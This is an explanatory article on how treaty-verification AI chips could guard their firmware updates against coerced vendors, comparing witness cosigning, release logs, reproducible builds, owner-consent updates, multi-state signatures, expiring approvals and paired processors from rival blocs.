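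The signature wouldn't prove that the government was responsible. The maker state could blame a thief, a dishonest employee or the vendor, or accuse the relying state of stealing the key and planting the evidence. The treaty could avoid much of this argument by making the maker state responsible for any validly signed image that wasn't on the agreed list, whoever ordered it. That would sometimes punish a state for a crime against its own vendor, but it would give the state a strong reason to protect the signing key.

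A hidden training run would be harder to prove, because the evidence would be in the maker state's data centre. Inspectors would need the right to take away a copy of the firmware. Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection also requires the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal a violation in itself.

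The promise not to use flaws would be the hardest to enforce. The attacker's code might disappear when the chip restarted, and even if inspectors found traces of it, they would have no signature to show whose it was.

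## Update rules that no single government can satisfy in secret

A treaty clause against compelled signing works only if each government keeps its promise or fears exposure. Engineers can also design chips so that the vendor's signature alone isn't enough to install firmware, or so that installing it always leaves a public record. A vendor under a secret order might then sign the altered firmware and still be unable to install it on chip 1001.

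Google has used one such rule in its phones since 2017. Researchers have built and tested another, called witness cosigning, but the rules designed specifically for AI chips are only proposals.

### Witness cosigning

In witness cosigning, a device accepts an update only if many independent parties have also signed it. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) designed a version called CoSi in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. The threats they considered include a government that coerces a vendor into sending compromised updates to particular users.

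Each witness *i* has a secret key *x*ᵢ and a public key *X*ᵢ = *G*^*x*ᵢ, where *G* is a fixed public value. The arithmetic is of a kind in which nobody knows a practical way to work back from the public key to the secret one. The device stores the witnesses' public keys and multiplies them together to get *X*. Signing an image whose hash is *S* takes four steps:

1. The vendor announces a signing round and can send the witnesses the image, so that they can start checking it.
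2. Each witness picks a new random secret *v*ᵢ and sends back *V*ᵢ = *G*^*v*ᵢ. The product of these values is *V*.
3. The vendor computes a challenge, *c* = Hash(*V*, *S*), and sends it to every witness.
4. Each witness that is willing to sign returns *r*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ − *c* × *x*ᵢ. The sum of these responses is *r*.

The finished signature is the pair (*c*, *r*). The device calculates *G*^*r* × *X*^*c*, hashes the result with *S*, and checks that the hash equals *c*. The secret keys cancel out and leave *V*, but only if every witness whose key is in *X* has responded. If some witnesses were offline, the signature lists them. The device then leaves their keys out of *X* and checks whether enough witnesses remain.

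Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 machines, adding a 200-millisecond delay to each round trip between witnesses. With 8,192 witnesses, a signature took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. CoSi's combined signature is less than 100 bytes if nearly every witness signs, and about 1,100 bytes at worst with 8,192 witnesses. The extra data is negligible for a firmware release, and so is the delay, since vendors spend weeks preparing one.

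The device can check the signature without contacting anyone, so someone who controls the network can't interfere with the check. This would also suit a data centre that blocks outside connections.

Witnesses can publish a record of every firmware image they sign and refuse to sign two images with the same version number, even though most of them couldn't tell whether an image was malicious. If the vendor made an altered version 8 for chip 1001, the witnesses could refuse to sign it because they would already have signed the ordinary version 8. If the vendor called the altered image version 9, anyone reading the witnesses' records could ask why no other customer had received version 9.

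A vendor under orders would therefore do better to hide the change in the image it sends to everyone, because that image would look normal to any witness that didn't analyse the code.

The vendor's government could also try to coerce enough witnesses. Syta and colleagues suggest grouping witnesses by region and requiring enough signatures from several regions, so that one group of allied states can't approve an update alone. The vendor also has to choose its witnesses, because if anyone could join, a government could sign up thousands of fake ones.

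Syta and colleagues suggest that a device could accept an update with few or no cosignatures if its owner unlocks it and starts the installation by hand. This exception protects a phone maker from witnesses who demand money or refuse to sign, but it would be dangerous for a verification chip. If the maker state wants to hide a training run in its own data centre, the chip's owner is cooperating with the state and would install the update by hand.

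The vendor's certificates need the same protection as its firmware, because otherwise the vendor could, on its own, certify a fake chip instead of altering a real one. Witnesses could sign a day's certificates as a single batch, much as CoSi's timestamping service combines many customers' requests.

### Release logs and reproducible builds

A public release log lists every firmware image a vendor has signed. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so the vendor can't delete or change an old entry without altering every later entry. Browsers can already check website certificates against logs like this.

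The log is much less useful if the chip will run an image that isn't in it, because the vendor could leave out the altered image and hope that nobody compares chip 1001's firmware with the log. Even if the chip requires proof that the image is in the log, a government that controls the log's signing key could make a false copy of the log, send it to one chip and show everyone else the real one.

Enough witnesses can prevent a chip from accepting a false copy of the log. Suppose the log has 3,001 witnesses, of whom up to 1,000 may be dishonest, and a chip accepts a copy only if 2,001 have signed it. Any two groups of 2,001 share at least 1,001 members, so at least one honest witness would have to sign both the real log and the false one, which an honest witness wouldn't do.

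A log shows that an image exists, but not what it does. With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the published source code gets an image identical to the vendor's. Reviewers can then read the source instead of the machine instructions, and compare hashes to confirm that it produces the vendor's image. Source code is much less reassuring without this check, as Britain's inspectors found when they couldn't match most of Huawei's code to its equipment.

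Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses could rebuild an update before signing it, though this might take hours. A witness that runs out of time could sign anyway, keep checking and raise an alarm later if it finds a problem. The vendor could therefore collect two signatures, one confirming that the witnesses have seen the update and another confirming that they have checked it.

An alarm two days late would still be useful against a 90-day training run, but altered firmware could copy a model's data in those two days. A verification chip should therefore wait for the second signature before installing an update, except perhaps for an urgent repair.

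A compelled vendor could still put the change in the source code and disguise it as a mistake. Readers found the logging function in AN.ON's published code, but its programmers had labelled it "crime detection", and an intelligence agency would presumably choose a less revealing name.

AI chip vendors may also refuse to publish their source code. They could instead show it to reviewers from each state, but the reviewers might look for flaws to exploit.

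Some current rules require source code to be published but don't require a build that matches it. Android's compatibility rules for version 17, which phone makers must follow, require publishing the source code of one component that handles network traffic for private data. That requirement doesn't mention a build that outsiders can reproduce.

### Updates that need the owner's consent

Google's Pixel 2 phone, released in 2017, has a separate security chip that checks the owner's passcode and guards the keys to their data. The Android Developers Blog (2018) explains that upgrading the firmware that checks the passcode normally requires entering the correct passcode. Someone refurbishing the phone can force an upgrade without it, but this destroys the secrets needed to read the old owner's data.

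The Enigma conference slides *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (2019) describe how Google managed updates on the Pixel 2. If the security chip needs a new program, the phone installs it next to the old one and moves each secret across when the owner next uses it. The Pixel 3 has a Google-designed security chip, Titan M, with custom firmware. Google's *Titan M makes Pixel 3 our most secure phone yet* says this firmware will never change unless the owner has entered the passcode. A 2018 post on the Android Developers Blog says even Google can't bypass this requirement.

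An order like the one Apple received in 2016 would therefore be much less useful against a Titan M. Google could sign firmware that allowed unlimited guesses, but the FBI would need the passcode to install it.

Other phone makers don't have to copy this. The Android 9 rules included a warning that the protection would probably become compulsory for phones with this kind of security chip, as the Enigma slides note. Eight versions later, Android still only "strongly" recommends it. A separate, stricter rule covers phones that can unlock their own storage after restarting for an update. Their makers must protect the data even from a thief who has the phone and can use any company's signing key.

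Apple's January 2026 security guide describes a different protection. The Secure Enclave, the part of Apple's chips that guards secrets, hashes its own operating system at start-up and uses the hash to produce certain keys. Altered software has a different hash, so it would produce different keys. But every legitimate update changes the hash too, so Apple needs a way to carry protected data over to the new software. Whether the design protects users from Apple itself depends on who can authorise that transfer.

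Requiring the owner's consent to an update works well for a phone in police custody, because the owner and the police want different things. It is less effective for AI chips, because an operator in the relying state may be deceived and one in the maker state may be complicit. Preventing a hidden training run would require consent from the relying state.

### Three signatures out of five

Petrie and Aarne propose giving several states power over updates to the guarantee processor, a small processor that checks whether an AI chip is following agreed rules. The processor stores a list of authorised signers and their public keys. It hashes a new firmware image, ignores signatures from anyone not on the list, counts each signer once and accepts the image if it has enough valid signatures.

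Suppose there are five signers, each in a different state, and three must approve. The vendor is in state A, which wants altered firmware on chip 1001. State A orders its signer to approve the image, and its ally, state B, orders its signer to do the same. The image then has only two signatures, so the chip rejects it. State A then tells the signer in state C that the image repairs a dangerous flaw and needs approval that day. The signer believes this and signs, and the chip accepts the altered firmware.

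The rule has failed, but A had to show the image to a signer it didn't control. If C's signer kept a copy, it might find the check for serial number 1001 a month later and publish it with A's and B's signatures. A government willing to give its own vendor a secret order might not take that risk.

C's signer could also have refused to approve anything it hadn't rebuilt from source. The chip could have required proof that all five signers had received the image, even though only three had to approve it. D and E would then have had a chance to object, but any signer could have delayed an update by pretending not to have received it.

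A higher threshold makes deception harder but also makes updates easier to block. The table assumes that A's own signer always complies and that each of the other four independently has a 10% chance of being coerced or deceived.

| Approvals required | Other signers A must win over | Chance that A succeeds | Refusals needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 5.2% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 0.4% | 2 |
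| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0.01% | 1 |

The 10% is only an illustration, and real signers wouldn't be independent. If B is a close ally of A, B's signer may be almost certain to comply. A then needs only one more signature under the three-of-five rule, and its chance of getting at least one from the remaining three signers rises to about 27%.

The law that applies to each signer matters as much as the number of signers. China's National Intelligence Law covers every organisation in the country, so three Chinese signers would provide little more protection than one. Australian agencies can order certain foreign companies to provide help they are already able to give, which for a firmware signer would include signing another image. A signer that does business in only one state would be harder for other governments to reach.

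A successful deception could also have permanent effects because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an update can change who approves later ones. If A got three signatures for an image that replaced the list of signers with a list of A's own signers, it would never need C again. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more approvals for some kinds of update, and changes to the list of signers should surely need the most.

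A signer may also have to prove that it has *not* secretly approved something. This is much harder than proving that a signature exists, which only requires showing it. Petrie and Aarne think that proving no secret signature exists would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signer's key.

### Approvals that expire

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie prefer a rule that every major state or bloc must approve each update. They expect powerful states to insist on a veto, because otherwise the others could agree on rules that slowed only one state's chips.

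But a veto wouldn't stop a state from keeping old firmware that suited it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each approval expire, for example after three months, or after one month for early versions likely to contain mistakes. The chip would then lock until its owner installed a newer version. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar system in which chips need regular licences that specify the oldest firmware version allowed. The licences could enter a data centre through a one-way connection that lets no data out.

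Expiry limits how long a deception lasts only if the update can't replace the code that checks the expiry date. Otherwise, the altered firmware for chip 1001 could ignore that date.

Because approvals expire, any one state can also threaten the others by refusing to approve the next version, which would lock everyone's chips when the current approval runs out. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way around the limits on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept working.

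To prevent this, they suggest letting a smaller group extend the current version's life. If one signature were enough, however, a state could publicly approve stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Chips running the old version could not detect that a new one existed. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three signers, any two could still demand concessions from the third by withholding their signatures.

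Attestation might expose a chip running the old version, unless its owner claimed that it had been lost in transit. Each state could also keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to approve two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

### Slower repairs

Every extra approval delays fixes. In the earlier example, China's industry ministry knew about a flaw for 58 days before the vendor released the fix. A 30-day review by five states would have extended that to 88 days.

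The review could reveal the flaw, because comparing the old code with the new often shows what was wrong. Five governments would then know how to attack the chips before any operator could install the fix. A faster process for emergencies would reduce this danger, but a deceptive government would use that same process, as A did with C's signer.

The states could ban updates altogether to avoid arguments over them. This would stop any government from ordering a malicious update, but it would also stop anyone from repairing a mistake. Apple, for example, cannot repair the checkm8 flaw in older iPhones because it is in their permanent start-up code. A ban would probably do more harm than good for a chip whose reports had to be accurate for years.

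A partial ban has a similar drawback. Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent fallback version that would always allow a limited amount of computing, even if the states couldn't agree on an update. This would protect owners from a complete shutdown. But if someone found a flaw in the fallback version, the states couldn't repair it without the owners' cooperation, and an owner who wanted to cheat would have no reason to cooperate.

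### Paired processors from rival blocs

Rival states could also avoid relying on each other's signatures by building two guarantee processors into each device. In Aarne and Petrie's version, each bloc designs and manufactures one processor to a shared specification, and everything passes through both. If the processors' outputs differ, the device locks.

Suppose the vendor in bloc A signs firmware that makes its processor count only every second clock cycle. After a million cycles, A's processor reports 500,000 and bloc B's reports a million, so the device locks instead of sending a false report. To hide the work, A would have to alter B's processor in the same way, but A's government has no authority over B's vendor.

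A vendor ordered to sabotage a rival's chips could exploit this protection simply by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this risk and suggest three processors, with the device following any two that agree. But the third would have to come from a manufacturer that neither bloc controlled.

Two processors can also agree on something false if both rely on the AI chip's own record of how much work it has done, because altered firmware on that chip could mislead them both. Petrie and Aarne would therefore place the guarantee processor on the data path into and out of the AI chip, and have it repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations.

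The part that compares the two outputs also needs protection, since anyone who could tamper with it could make it ignore a mismatch. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting it inside several nested tamper-resistant enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They accept that duplication would cost more, but think the proposal could still be viable if overhead rose from, say, 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

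### From paper to silicon

Engineers already run identical processors side by side to catch accidental faults in safety equipment. Nobody is known to have paired processors from rival states for an AI chip, and multi-state approval of AI firmware is also only a proposal. CoSi is further along. Syta and colleagues published working code and added it to Google's certificate log software, which took less than a week of one person's time, but this was a prototype that protected certificates rather than firmware.

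An ordinary firmware update couldn't make any of these rules binding on today's AI chips. The new firmware could require extra signatures for later versions, but the chip's permanent start-up code would still accept anything with the vendor's signature. A vendor under orders could therefore sign an image that left out the new rule. The permanent code has to enforce the rule, which generally means making new chips.

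Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build a guarantee processor into new AI chips and for those chips to replace the old ones in the most advanced AI work. If a manufacturer started now, the new chips would take over that work between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding a separate device to existing chips might take two to four years if it went smoothly. The vendor would still control the AI chip through its signature, but the added device could check some of what the chip did.

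Vendors also have a legal reason to adopt such rules early, since British law bars these changes while a technical capability notice is under review. A vendor that had already given up the power to update chips on its own could truthfully tell the government that it was unable to comply.

### What gets past every signer

An update can be dangerous even if every signer has read and approved the code. A vendor under orders could leave a small mistake, such as a missing check on the length of a message, in a long and otherwise useful release, and tell its government how to exploit it. If someone found the mistake, the vendor could plausibly call it an accident, because programmers often make similar ones unintentionally. Better review makes this kind of sabotage harder.

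A vendor could also hide a second public key in the chip at manufacture. The chip would normally demand signatures from three of five states, but would also accept an image signed with the matching secret key. No log would contain that image, and no witness would see it. Reading the approved firmware wouldn't reveal the second key if the vendor had built it into the circuits.

Hardware changes can go unnoticed. According to TechRadar's *Apple quietly updated some of its top hardware due to security risks*, Apple altered the Secure Enclave in three of its processors partway through production in autumn 2020 without announcing it. The change was apparently meant to improve security, and the processors kept the same names. A rule about firmware signatures wouldn't have revealed a hostile hardware change made the same way.

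Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states guard against altered hardware by designing the chip together and justifying each design choice. They cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers. They would also station inspectors from each bloc in the factories, lock the manufacturing equipment to the approved design, and have someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor.

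Even an honestly made chip is vulnerable to an operator with the right equipment. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs a chip's power supply at the exact moment it checks a signature, which can make the chip accept unsigned firmware. A chip that required five signatures could fail in the same way if it had no defence against this attack. The maker state could then cheat in its own data centres without ordering anyone to sign firmware, though it would have to attack the chips one by one.
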